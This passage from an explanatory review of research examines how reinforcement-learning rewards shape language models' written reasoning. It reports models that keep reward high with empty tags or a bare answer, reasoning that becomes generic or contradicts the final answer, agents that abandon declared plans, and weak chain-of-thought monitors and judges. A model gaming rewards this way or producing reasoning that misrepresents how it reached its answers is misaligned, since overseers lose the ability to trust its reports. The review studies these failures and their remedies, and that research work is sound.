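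A model can be accurate even when its reasoning is unreadable. Wang and colleagues trained a model on the sail problem, and after about 1,400 steps its solutions to that problem contained long passages of multilingual gibberish mixed with correct calculations. It still got the answer right almost every time. On the test problems, its reasoning stayed readable and its accuracy high.

In one of the longer runs by Du and colleagues, the model learned to answer the training problems with only a tagged answer and no reasoning. Its average output shrank from 205 tokens to 9, while the reward stayed high. It still wrote solutions of normal length for GSM8K and MATH-500 problems that it had not seen in training. A developer who checked only the reward and the test outputs would have missed the change.

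A fall in accuracy is just as ambiguous. Suppose a model solves the baker's problem by writing "7 × 12 = 74, and 74 − 59 = 15." The plan is right and the second step uses the result of the first, but the multiplication error makes the answer wrong. Du and colleagues caused a similar failure by suppressing internal features that their trained model used for arithmetic. Lenient accuracy on GSM8K fell from 35.8% to 24.2%, and in one example the model still wrote steps that appeared structured but got the numbers wrong.

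Accuracy is better evidence that a model uses a section when the system is designed so that later steps need it. MEM1 deletes its agent's earlier search results, so any fact the agent later uses from them must normally have been kept in its notes. The deletion creates this dependence whether or not training includes a format reward. Even so, the agent could have known the answer before it searched, and a correct answer alone does not show which part of the notes it used, if any.

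## How reasoning inside the tags becomes empty or generic

Neither an outcome reward nor a format reward grades the text between the tags, so training can change that text in any way that doesn't lower the score. In some experiments the reasoning shrank to one sentence or disappeared. In others it stayed fluent but stopped depending on the problem.

### Empty tags in SIEVE

Shi, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Visual Reasoning with Iterative Evidence Refinement*, report the most direct case. Their method, SIEVE, trains a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to look at an image again while it reasons. When the model outputs a request for another look, the system inserts a stored numerical representation of the relevant region, called an embedding, into the model's reasoning. The team used GRPO to train versions of Qwen3-VL with 4 and 8 billion parameters on about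 1,500 images. The reward had four parts, each worth its full weight or nothing:

| Part | Weight | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 0.6 | A correct final answer |
| Format | 0.3 | Reasoning followed by an answer, with a request for another look if there are several turns |
| Embedding | 0.5 | A correct answer after at least one further look |
| Action | 0.2 | Reasoning that is not too short, and a clear decision to look again or to answer |

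Without the part of the action reward that discourages short reasoning, the model began to output empty reasoning tags, and responses suddenly became much shorter on average. An empty block passes the format check, and the other three rewards did not encourage the model to fill it. A correct answer after a further look earned 1.4 with or without reasoning.

Shi and colleagues support this with training curves and a short description, but they do not count the empty blocks or give the accuracy of the model that produced them. The longest responses also became erratic and repetitive, so the model did not always stop writing. It is also unclear what they removed. In the text, they attribute the change in length to the missing penalty for short reasoning, but the caption describes a comparison with and without all the action rewards.

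Developers can also penalise empty reasoning blocks directly. *Structure Over Scale* deducts 0.6 points for an empty block, so a correct answer in the full template earns 1.15 points if the block is empty and 1.75 if it contains any text. Because a single word avoids the deduction, the rule can prevent empty reasoning but not generic reasoning.

### Better answers with trivial reasoning

Generic reasoning appeared in an early attempt to reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero with images. In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct, a model with about 2 billion parameters, on spatial questions. A response earned one point for a correct answer and another for putting its thinking and answer in the right tags. Accuracy on CV-Bench, a set of 2,638 questions about images, rose from 55.64% to 66.03%.

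The model's responses became much shorter early in training and stayed short. When asked whether a box or a desk was closer to the camera, the trained model wrote that it would measure the distance from the camera to each object, then answered "box" without giving any distances. The sentence about measuring would fit any question about which of two things is closer.

The written reasoning is unlikely to explain the better answers. Zhou and colleagues also tried freezing either the part of the model that processes images or the part that processes language, and training only the rest. Accuracy reached 68.34% with the image part frozen and 65.35% with the language part frozen, but the responses stayed short and trivial in both cases. Training the whole model gave 63.57% in this comparison, below the 66.03% reported elsewhere in the paper, so the ranking of the three set-ups is weak evidence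 of which is best.

Part of the shortening may come from the training formula. The version of GRPO in this study divides each rollout's learning signal by its number of tokens. If two correct rollouts both have an advantage of 0.58, each token gets a weight of 0.029 in a 20-token rollout and 0.0029 in a 200-token one. This favours short correct answers but also penalises long wrong answers less per token, so the overall effect depends on how often the model is right. Tang and colleagues saw outputs grow when they did not divide by length.

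Zhou and colleagues tried to lengthen the model's reasoning by adding 0.001 points to the reward for every token. The responses grew much longer, but accuracy hardly changed. In one example, the model described where a giraffe stood relative to a person, then kept listing places where the two were not, until it reached the token limit. If that limit was the 700 tokens used in the main experiment, the length reward could reach 0.7 points, compared with 1 for a correct answer. When all the answers in a group are right and correctly tagged, only length can make their rewards differ.

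The same team got a different result with the base version of the model, which had no instruction tuning. Its responses first became shorter, as it stopped writing HTML code, and then grew steadily while accuracy on CV-Bench rose from 31.38% to 59.47%. It sometimes reconsidered its earlier judgements. The team considers this the more successful replication, but the instruction-tuned model with the trivial reasoning still scored about 7 points higher, so these questions may not need much written reasoning.

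### Explanations that shrink to a label

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem at Meta, where a model decides whether a post or an account breaks a policy. The prompts divide the review into steps, with a policy to apply at each step and a conclusion at the end. During training, the model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some had almost no content before the final "true" or "false".

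This run is not clear evidence about format rewards, because Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to a reward for matching the correct final label and mention no format reward for that run. Their format reward appears later in the paper, as one of four equally weighted terms meant to fix such problems. The others score accuracy, length and the quality of the reasoning.

The shrinking explanations also made the factual error rate a misleading measure of quality. The rate fell during training, but Liu and colleagues found that this was mostly because shorter explanations contain fewer factual statements that could be wrong. The model was no better at basing its reasoning on the policy.

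Fine-tuning on worked examples before reinforcement learning made the reasoning more stable but led to more factual errors. The model kept its orderly layout and wrote plausible explanations for the correct label, even when the policy or the content did not support them.

A later comparison starts from accuracy and format rewards. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of violations a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

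| Rewards | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and format | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Accuracy, format and length | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy, format, length and reasoning quality | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The length reward favours explanations within a target range. It made no difference to one model's score and may have helped the other, although the margins of error are about ±0.1. Both models scored highest when a judge also graded the reasoning.

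### Reasoning that fits every problem

An explanation of normal length can also be empty in the sense that it would fit any problem. *RAGEN-2*, by Wang and colleagues, is the most thorough study of this. It builds on the split described earlier between input dependence, $I(X;Z)$, and the variety among attempts at the same problem, $H(Z \mid X)$. Developers often monitor only the second quantity, called conditional entropy, to check that training is going well. The two can move independently, which gives four possible states:

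| | Reasoning differs between problems | Reasoning is the same for all problems |
|---|---|---|
| **Attempts at one problem vary** | Diverse reasoning | Template collapse |
| **Attempts at one problem are alike** | Compressed reasoning | Low-entropy collapse |

In template collapse, entropy stays high, so monitoring entropy does not reveal the problem. "Template" here means a habit of phrasing that the model acquires during training, not an output template set by a developer. Template collapse can occur with or without required tags.

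Wang and colleagues detect the collapse with the retrieval test described earlier, which measures how often a piece of reasoning is more likely after the prompt that produced it than after any other prompt in the batch. In a batch of $P$ prompts, fully generic reasoning passes at the chance rate of $1/P$, or 12.5% for 8 prompts.

A second measure compares the likelihood under the true prompt, $X_i$, with the average over the batch:

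$$\log p(Z \mid X_i) - \log\left(\frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} p(Z \mid X_j)\right)$$

This value is zero if the reasoning is equally likely after all $P$ prompts. If the reasoning is plausible only after its own prompt, the value is $\log P$, which is about 4.2 for 64 prompts. "7 × 12 = 84, and 84 − 59 = 25" would score well for the baker's problem, while "identify the important quantities" would score close to zero. But a block that only repeats the question would also score well, so neither measure shows that the reasoning is good.

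The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B for up to 400 rounds on tasks that include Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and FrozenLake, in which an agent crosses a slippery grid. Without countermeasures, retrieval accuracy fell early, well before the success rate did, while entropy remained high. Across runs with different settings, one measure of input dependence had a correlation of 0.39 with success, while the entropy measures had slightly negative correlations, between −0.11 and −0.14.

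A correlation of 0.39 allows many exceptions. In one set of Sokoban runs, the model with the highest success rate, 45%, had a retrieval accuracy of only 36%. Another model had a retrieval accuracy of 91% but solved 16% of the puzzles. The test is useful as a warning that reasoning has become generic, but it can't replace a measure of performance.

A format check is even less useful as a warning. In these runs, outputs lost 0.1 points if they lacked the required tags, and some runs had nearly perfect formatting while their input dependence was low.

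### Why weak rewards may make reasoning generic

Wang and colleagues trace template collapse to updates in which the reward has too little influence. Each update combines a push towards higher rewards with the effect of regularisation, the extra terms that keep training stable. These terms are the KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which encourages varied output. For a prompt $x$, the size of the push from the rewards has an upper limit:

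$$\lVert g_{\text{task}}(x) \rVert \le C \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R \mid x)}$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}(R \mid x)$ is the variance of the rewards among attempts at that prompt, and $C$ is a constant. If all the attempts earn the same reward, the limit is zero and only the regularisation remains. According to Wang and colleagues, regularisation acts the same way whatever the problem. Many such updates could therefore leave the model with varied, fluent reasoning that is no longer connected to the problem.

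Their measurements support the first part of this account. When they sorted prompts by reward variance, the effect of the rewards grew with the variance, while the effect of regularisation stayed about the same. They also trained four Sokoban models, each on a different quarter of the prompts. The model trained on the prompts with the highest variance solved 21.1% of the puzzles and scored 0.95 for input dependence, while the one trained on the lowest solved 11.0% and scored 0.73. But a model learns little from prompts with nearly equal rewards even without regularisation, so the lower success rate alone doesn't show that regularisation caused it.

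Another difficulty with blaming the KL penalty is that it pulls the model towards the starting model, whose reasoning presumably varies with the problem. In an appendix to the paper, input dependence held steady in runs that used KL or entropy regularisation as a countermeasure, but fell sharply in the run without one. So weak rewards may well contribute to template collapse, but the role of regularisation is less certain.

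Wang and colleagues do not include format rewards in their stated cause, and they did not test training without their format penalty. Format rewards could still play a minor role. When every attempt at a problem fails and one also lacks a tag, the rewards differ only because of the layout, and the required layout is the same for every problem. An update based on that difference teaches the model nothing about how to reason about that particular problem.

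The proposed remedy is to skip prompts with little variation in reward. The program ranks the prompts in each batch by reward variance and keeps those at the top until they account for 90% of the batch's total variance. If eight prompts have variances of 5, 3, 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, it keeps the first three. The table shows the highest success rate during training, first without the filter and then with it.

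| Model and method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | MetaMathQA (mathematics) | Countdown (number puzzles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | 12.9% → 28.9% | 67.0% → 77.9% | 92.6% → 93.2% | 97.9% → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 12.1% → 21.1% | 70.9% → 67.9% | 91.2% → 92.4% | 95.7% → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 42.4% → 47.3% | 85.0% → 84.4% | 84.0% → 95.7% | 97.7% → 98.0% |

Across all the models and methods tested, the filter raised the score in 30 of 40 comparisons and lowered it in 8. It worked best when some prompts had much more variation than others. When all the prompts had similar variation, it mostly discarded useful data.

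But better performance did not always come with more specific reasoning. In a separate Sokoban comparison, the filter raised success from 12.9% to 23.6% and the score for input dependence from 0.83 to 1.80. An alternative that kept every prompt but used only the best and worst attempts also raised success, to 16.8%, but input dependence fell to 0.20, meaning the reasoning became more generic.

### Why useless text can persist

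Reasoning often survives training even when the model no longer needs it, because an outcome reward reinforces text that tends to accompany right answers, whether or not the text helped to produce them. Reasoning that remains without helping to produce the answer is called **vestigial reasoning**, by analogy with organs that a species no longer uses.

A model that checks posts for banned advertising might, early in training, be right 90% of the time when it writes "this post links to a shop" and 70% of the time when it doesn't. Outputs with the sentence get higher reward on average, so the sentence becomes common. With more training, the model learns to recognise banned advertising directly and is right 90% of the time with or without the sentence. Writing it then has no effect on the average reward, so training stops favouring the sentence but doesn't discourage it either.

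A generic sentence inside the tags may never have been useful. GRPO applies one advantage to the whole rollout, so a remark that happens to appear in several successful outputs becomes more likely along with the rest. A model can even learn to make the right decision while giving an unrelated reason for it, as long as the two keep appearing together.

By this argument, when reasoning doesn't help the model answer, a slight pressure toward shorter or longer output can determine whether the model keeps producing it. A small length penalty could remove it. A minimum length, such as the 100 characters that Wu and colleagues required in their multilingual training, would preserve some text without making it useful. This may be why SIEVE's tags became empty while other models write at length about problems they can already solve.

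Removing leftover reasoning is not clearly an improvement, because the text can still offer some clue, though an unreliable one, about what the model used to consider. Strong pressure to be brief might also teach a model to pack its reasoning into fewer words that are harder for people to read.

### When training makes reasoning more explicit

Reinforcement learning can also have the opposite effect. In *R³*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B to direct a simulated robot that pushes blocks into patterns. At each step, the model reasons in ordinary language, then gives a short instruction, such as moving the blue cube to the right, to a separate program that controls the robot. The model first learned from reasoning written by Gemini 3 Flash. Reinforcement learning then rewarded instructions that matched an expert's, with partial credit for ones that would have a similar effect.

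The team examined the model's reasoning on the same 30 scenes at each stage. First-person planning appeared in 11 responses from the original model, 15 after training on the examples and 23 after reinforcement learning. Between the last two stages, the average length rose from 563 to 696 characters. In one case, the trained model identified a mismatch between its plan and the scene and revised the plan.

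Phrases that sound like planning are weak evidence on their own, and mentions of an earlier step or plan fell from 5 to 2 to 1 over the same stages. Cutting the reasoning short often made the robot less successful, which is stronger evidence. The model arranged three blocks in a V 69.2% of the time with its full reasoning, 26.6% with only the first 50 tokens and 20.3% with none. On some other tasks, such as clearing half the board, removing the reasoning made almost no difference. Some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar situation, since the model had always reasoned during training.

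A fairer comparison is with a model trained from the start to give instructions without reasoning. The reasoning model did better on all five task types that neither had seen in training, with an average success rate of 39.9% against 31.6%.

There was no separate format reward, although a response without a readable instruction earned nothing for accuracy. There was, however, a penalty for responses of fewer than 80 words. A response of $n$ words below that limit lost

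$$\min\left(1,\ \log_2\frac{80}{n}\right)$$

points. That is 0.42 points at 60 words and a full point at 40 or fewer, as much as a perfect instruction could earn. The penalty made it costly to skip the reasoning and may explain some of the increase in length. It cannot explain why the reasoning helped.

The tasks themselves are a more likely explanation. Wu and colleagues argue that a model may discard its reasoning if a task is short or if it can be solved from the current image alone. They therefore chose tasks that take many instructions, with a robot that often fails to carry them out correctly, so the model has to work out what went wrong and what remains to be done. By contrast, the questions in the 2-billion-parameter study needed only a short answer about a single image, and Meta's model had to produce little more than "true" or "false".

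The training data also left out steps where the expert repeated the previous instruction. The expert often did this several times in a row, and in early experiments the model learned to repeat the previous instruction whatever the scene looked like. Without those steps, the model had to choose a new instruction to earn the reward.

A more general result also suggests that GRPO does not inherently favour brief reasoning. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) examines why training pushed a model towards its thinking mode. Among correct responses, those with larger advantages read more like output from that mode. As usual with GRPO, rare successes received the largest advantages. The only correct response in a group received 1.79, while each of four correct responses received 0.45. If rare successes on hard problems tend to involve more deliberate reasoning, GRPO will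 strongly reinforce that reasoning. A single training update on these responses shifted the model's internal activity towards the thinking mode.

However, a task's difficulty alone does not keep the reasoning from becoming generic. *RAGEN-2* found template collapse on Sokoban, which also requires planning many moves ahead because a box pushed into a corner cannot come out again. Without the filter, the 3-billion-parameter model solved only about 13% of the puzzles, so in many groups every attempt probably failed in much the same way. The robot model earned a reward for each instruction, with partial credit, so there were more chances for useful reasoning to score higher than useless reasoning.

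## Whether answers and actions follow the written reasoning

Reasoning can be specific to the problem and still have no effect on the answer. Researchers test for this in two ways. In an **agreement test**, they check whether the answer matches the conclusion of the reasoning. In a **substitution test**, they change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes with it.

### Why agreement does not prove use

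In the worked solution to the baker's problem, the work and the answer both reach 25. A model would pass an agreement test whether it used this work or had memorized the answer in training. Distinguishing these cases requires a substitution test, such as planting an error in the work and checking whether the answer changes.

Disagreement between the written reasoning and the answer is more informative than agreement. If the reasoning ends in 35 and the model answers 25, the answer did not come from the stated conclusion, although the model may have used an earlier part of the reasoning. Checking for disagreement can also miss vague reasoning, since the generic text produced by template collapse may not reach a conclusion that the answer could contradict.

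Most agreement tests use a language model as the judge, and these judges can be poor. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, gave a jury of three OpenAI models some security analyses of computer code, along with the code and the reference answers. The jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Judges probably do better in agreement tests, because comparing a conclusion with an answer is easier.

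Li and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could detect when a hint had changed a model's answer. The monitor succeeded on a small set of cases, but so did a rule that used only the final answer. The monitor's success is therefore not evidence that the reasoning reflected how the model reached its answer.

### Answers that contradict the reasoning

Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-CARE*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, on first-person videos of everyday tasks, where it had to choose the next action from several options. After GRPO, its accuracy on the hardest of three test sets rose from 31.3% to 46.7%. But according to GPT-4.1, the reasoning supported the answer in only 57.9% of outputs. In one case, the reasoning proposed moving a ball to the golf tee, but the model answered "hit ball with club". Chen and colleagues give no consistency rate from before training,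 so this figure does not show that GRPO reduced consistency.

Chen and colleagues' remedy is a bonus for correct rollouts whose reasoning makes the answer likely. They give the question and the reasoning to a second copy of the model, which changes more slowly during training, and calculate the probability it assigns to the answer. Correct rollouts that score about average or better among the correct ones in their group earn up to 0.5 extra points. They also removed the KL penalty, arguing that it applies mostly to the reasoning, which is longer than the answer, and so prevents the reasoning from adapting.

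| Training | Accuracy, hardest set | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.7% | 57.9% |
| GRPO without the KL penalty | 51.3% | 70.0% |
| No KL penalty, likelihood bonus | 53.4% | 82.4% |
| No KL penalty, bonus if the copy reaches the right answer from the reasoning | 49.4% | 86.4% |

About half of the 24.5-point gain in consistency came from removing the KL penalty. The last row has the highest consistency but lower accuracy, which the researchers attribute to randomness in the copy's answers. Both bonuses can reward reasoning whose earlier steps do not support the answer, because a model can make its answer more likely by stating it at the end of the reasoning.

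Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, measured consistency between reasoning and answers before and after GRPO. They started from a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on worked examples and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They propose ACRE as a remedy for inconsistency.

| Model | MathVista accuracy | MathVista consistency | MMVU accuracy | MMVU consistency |
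|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 68.0% | 85.2% | 61.3% | 82.3% |
| After GRPO | 70.4% | 81.3% | 60.8% | 79.7% |
| After ACRE | 71.5% | 87.5% | 65.6% | 82.8% |

On MathVista, which tests mathematics with images, accuracy rose while consistency fell. On MMVU, which tests reasoning about videos, accuracy and consistency both fell slightly. Human experts also found lower consistency after GRPO, but they checked only 50 outputs per benchmark, and the differences amount to three outputs on one benchmark and two on the other.

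During training, ACRE keeps the reasoning from each rollout, shuffles the answer options and has the model choose again. It adds 1 point to the rollout's reward if both choices are correct, 0.9 if only one is, and 0.3 if both are the same wrong answer. The model generates only a short answer in the second pass, which limits the added training time. In one comparison, training took 5.6 GPU hours with the second pass and 4.5 without it.

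The same shuffling also measures consistency. On MMVU, the model chose the same option again 31.4% of the time before GRPO, 49.8% after GRPO and 74.6% after ACRE. GRPO therefore made the model more consistent by this measure, but less consistent according to the judge.

Both results can be right. Huang and colleagues point out that the worked examples often end with a phrase such as "thus the answer is (C)". If the options are then shuffled, a model that follows this text literally will choose C again, which is now a different option. A model can pass the test by ignoring its reasoning and answering from the video. A higher score may therefore mean that the reasoning describes the chosen option properly, or that the model relies less on its reasoning.

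### How inconsistency grows during training

Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful GRPO*, provide the clearest evidence that contradictions between reasoning and answers can become more common during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on worked examples and then applied GRPO, with a reward split equally between accuracy and format. Over 1,000 steps, average accuracy on seven tests of spatial reasoning rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, while the share of outputs whose reasoning contradicted the answer rose from 7.4% to 26.1% (24.5% in the paper's abstract). In one example, the reasoning pointed to a lamp, but the model correctly answered that it was a box.

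The written reasoning may not have contributed much to the accuracy. Before training, the original model scored 64.2% when it answered directly and 59.7% when the prompt asked it to reason first. After training, the reasoning model scored only about a point higher than the original model did when answering directly. MindCube had the highest rate of inconsistent outputs, at 57.1%.

Kancheti and colleagues tried several remedies. All of them use a language model to judge whether the answer follows from the reasoning, and most also reward accurate descriptions of the image. The simplest adds these scores to the reward, and another multiplies them in. The main method, Faithful GRPO, first calculates a separate advantage for each score:

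$$A = A_{\text{task}} + \lambda_C A_C + \lambda_S A_S + \lambda_G A_G$$

Here $C$ stands for consistency, $S$ for the accuracy of the sentences about the image, and $G$ for how well any boxes the model draws match the right regions. The weights $\lambda$ change during training. For consistency, the rule is

$$\lambda_C \leftarrow \lambda_C + 0.05 \times (0.95 - \bar{c})$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the share of correct answers in the batch that follow from their reasoning. If that share is 75%, the weight rises by 0.01. If it is 99%, the weight falls by 0.002. Wrong answers do not count towards consistency, because otherwise the model could earn credit for coherent reasoning to a wrong conclusion.

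| Training | Accuracy | Inconsistent outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and format only | 65.2% | 26.1% |
| Scores added to the reward | 65.0% | 4.2% |
| Scores multiplied into the reward | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Separate advantage for consistency only | 66.2% | 0.5% |
| Separate advantages for all scores, fixed weights | 66.3% | 1.1% |
| Separate advantages for all scores, changing weights | 67.2% | 1.7% |

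Adding the scores together removed most of the contradictions with almost no loss of accuracy. Calculating a separate advantage for each score removed nearly all the rest. Separate scaling prevents large differences in one score from outweighing small differences in another. This explains the improvement better than Kancheti and colleagues' argument that separate scaling stops a score from cancelling out when it is the same for every rollout in a group. Such a score contributes nothing to the advantage either way.

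A different judge, GPT-5.4, assessed the final outputs, so the model probably did not just learn the quirks of one judge. However, the consistency score depends only on whether the text and the answer match, so a model that chose its answer first and wrote reasoning to fit would score perfectly. The other two scores make invented descriptions less rewarding, and the share of accurate statements about the images rose from 72.7% to 86.0%, but neither score tests whether the model used those statements to reach its answer.

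### A correct box with the wrong label

Sun, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Thoughts with Answers*, study a task in which a person states a need, such as something to hold soapy water, and the model draws a box around a suitable object in a photograph. Two rollouts with the same box earn the same reward, even if the reasoning in one of them names the wrong object. The researchers call this mismatch between reasoning and answer **thinking drift**.

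One study measured drift in a version of UniVG-R1, an existing training method, applied to Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The model first learned from worked examples, then trained for 500 steps with a format reward and a reward for overlap between the model's box and the correct one. On 10,000 test cases, the share of correct boxes rose from 61.4% to 62.7%, and drift rose from 4.01% to 4.98% of all cases. Reinforcement learning corrected 539 boxes that had been wrong, but 85 of these (15.8%) came with the wrong category of object.

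Sun and colleagues point out that 15.8% is 2.4 times the rate among correct boxes before reinforcement learning. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the model had previously failed all 539 cases, so they are likely to be harder than average. The overall rise is small but unlikely to be due to chance, since 229 cases drifted only after training and 132 only before it.

The measurement is also indirect, because the program checks a category label next to the box in the answer, and nobody judged the text in the think block. The figures therefore show only that two parts of the answer disagree. The prompt did not ask for a label, which the model had learned to add from earlier examples.

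Their remedy, Rita, adds two rewards. To compute the first, called the thinking score, the program keeps the model's reasoning, replaces its answer with the correct one, and averages the probabilities the model gives that answer's tokens. For the second, it subtracts 0.1 from the box's overlap and multiplies the result by the thinking score. If the thinking score is 0.8, a box with an overlap of 0.7 receives a reward of 0.48, and a box that misses completely receives −0.08.

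The table compares models trained with and without these rewards on ordinary and unusual requests, such as asking for a chair to sit on or to stand on.

| Rewards | Correct label, ordinary | Correct label, unusual | Correct label and box, ordinary | Correct label and box, unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap and format | 83.7% | 71.5% | 61.4% | 54.4% |
| With both new rewards | 86.6% | 75.0% | 63.7% | 56.5% |

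The second reward did not help without the first. Scoring the model's own answer in place of the correct one did not help either, perhaps because it also rewards confident mistakes.

Whether Rita reduced drift is less clear. The trained model drew a correct box in 67.9% of ordinary cases and 62.4% of unusual ones. Subtracting the cases where the label was also correct leaves 4.2% and 5.9% with a correct box and the wrong label. The average is about 5%, the same as for the UniVG-R1 model after reinforcement learning, though the comparison is rough because the two models were fine-tuned differently. Rita's clearest benefit is that the model gives the correct label more often.

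It is unknown whether format rewards contribute to any of these contradictions. GRPO-CARE, ACRE, Faithful GRPO and Rita all include a format reward, but none of the studies compares training with and without one.

### Replacing the text in a think block

Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, ran a substitution test on image generators that write a passage about the picture before drawing it. They kept the generator, prompt and random starting point the same and replaced only the passage. They did not train any models, so the study does not measure the effect of a format reward.

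The main benchmark, WISE, uses prompts that describe things without naming them, such as "a bird embodying French heritage". A language model scored each image from 0 to 2. The table shows results for BAGEL, an image generator with a built-in think mode, which scored 0.87 with an empty think block.

| Text in the think block | Average words | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Generic advice about photography | 139 | −0.05 |
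| BAGEL's own reasoning | 131 | +0.40 |
| BAGEL's own name for the object | 8 | +0.20 |
| One sentence from an outside language model | 30 | +0.34 |
| The benchmark's description of the right object | 37 | +0.64 |

The content mattered, because filler of the same length had no effect. But it did not have to come from the generator's own reasoning. On prompts where the researchers tried both, the outside sentence and BAGEL's reasoning differed by 0.04, which is within the margin of error. The advantage of the benchmark's description over BAGEL's reasoning is less certain, because two human annotators found almost no difference between them on 40 prompts.

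The reasoning seems to help by identifying what to draw. The name BAGEL gave the object raised the score by 0.33 when it was right and 0.05 when it was wrong. When BAGEL could already draw the right thing without a passage, its own reasoning gave no measurable benefit.

Two other systems showed a similar pattern. The developers of T2I-R1 trained its reasoning with reinforcement learning. The other system used a language model to write instructions for a separate image generator, SDXL, which reads only the first 77 tokens. Any text past that limit could not affect the image, however sensible it looked. When Xu and colleagues cut the instructions to fit the limit, 272 of 286 images stayed byte-for-byte identical.

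They then tested whether the generators carry out a plan. For 20 simple scenes, they wrote plans that specified a colour, a number of objects, a left-right arrangement and an object to leave out, then changed one detail at a time.

- **Colour** usually had an effect. Stating it made the right colour more common by 45 to 58 percentage points, depending on the generator.
- **Number** had little effect. Changing two objects to five in the plan made five objects at most 12 points more common.
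- **Left-right arrangement** had almost no effect when the plan stated it, with changes between −7 and +7 points.
- **Absence** could backfire. With BAGEL and SDXL, a sentence such as "there is no bottle anywhere in the scene" made the bottle more likely to appear.

Most of this weakness comes from BAGEL's limited ability to draw, not from the think block. BAGEL did only slightly better when the same sentences were in the user's prompt. Xu and colleagues conclude that the image generator treats the passage as a description of what to draw, not as a plan to execute.

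These results do not transfer directly to language models. In an image generator, a separate stage turns the passage into a picture, whereas a language model writes its reasoning and its answer in one continuous text. The study also does not show that reasoning is unnecessary, because a model may need reasoning to work out which bird the prompt means.

### Whether agents carry out their plans

An agent's equivalent of an answer is a series of actions, which a program can compare with the agent's plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to write a plan and then work through the task one action at a time. The models could see the plan as they worked but were free to depart from it.

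A program removes any text in the plan that does not describe an action, then matches each remaining step to the agent's actions. The agent counts as following the plan only if its actions include every step the program can score, in the planned order. Extra actions between steps are allowed. If the plan is to take an apple, heat it and put it on the table, the agent can open a cupboard along the way and still pass, but it fails if it never heats the apple.

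The table shows the share of attempts that preserved the plan.

| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena (websites) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

Oota and colleagues summarise the first three rows as 22–45%, which leaves out the 12.1%.

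Agents preserved longer plans less often. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek preserved 39.2% of plans with four or five steps and 10.0% of those with eight to ten. Much of this decline arises because a plan counts as preserved only if the agent carries out every step, so an agent can follow most of a plan and still fail. If an agent carried out each step correctly 81% of the time, it would preserve about 39% of the shorter plans and 15% of nine-step plans.

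The matching is also uncertain. On 100 household attempts, the program's agreement with two human annotators was 0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.35, so even people find it hard to decide whether an agent followed its plan.

The researchers also built systems in which a program gives the agent each part of the plan in turn. They measured adherence, the share of planned steps that the agent completed before it ran out of moves. On ALFWorld, adherence was 86–93% for plans fixed in advance and 79–85% for longer plans with subgoals. It was 100% when the model could revise the remaining steps after each one, but such a plan is easier to complete because it can be changed to fit what happens.

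Following the plan did not always help much. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek completed 44.0% of tasks with no plan, 48.0% with a plan in view and 55.6% when the program enforced a fixed plan. Enforcing a fixed plan made almost no difference for Qwen, at 55.0% compared with 54.0%. The largest gains came from systems that also changed how the agent worked, for example by trying several plans and choosing the best result. Abandoning a plan can be sensible if an object is not where the agent expected it to be.

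This test checks only whether the plan and the actions agree, so even a perfect match would not show that the plan guided the actions. An agent might heat the apple before serving it because the task requires it, whatever the plan says. Oota and colleagues did no training, so their results cannot isolate the effect of a format reward.

### Correct plans followed by wrong actions

*PACT* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses training to address the mismatch between reasoning and action in agents that operate phones and computers through the screen. An agent may write that it will tap a plus button but then output a command to open an app. GRPO gives the whole rollout one advantage, so the update discourages the correct plan along with the wrong action.

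PACT finds these cases by comparing both parts with a correct action that an annotator has supplied. The program searches the last four sentences of the reasoning for an explicit next step. A rollout qualifies if the step matches the correct action but the agent's action matches neither. PACT then makes two changes:

1. It protects the plan by setting any negative advantage on the plan's tokens to zero. If the rollout's advantage is −0.58, the action still gets −0.58, but the plan gets 0.
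2. It repairs the action by pairing the same reasoning with the correct action and training the model to prefer that action to the one it gave.

The team trained four versions of Qwen3.5-9B. All four earned 0.5 points for including the required tags and lost 0.5 for omitting them, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the format reward. The table shows success on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks, and the share of actions that matched the stated plan on recorded phone screens, where a program could judge the match.

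| Training | Tasks completed | Actions matching the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 60.3% | 83.7% |
| With repair of wrong actions, whatever the plan | 61.2% | 80.0% |
| With repair only after correct plans | 62.9% | 86.4% |
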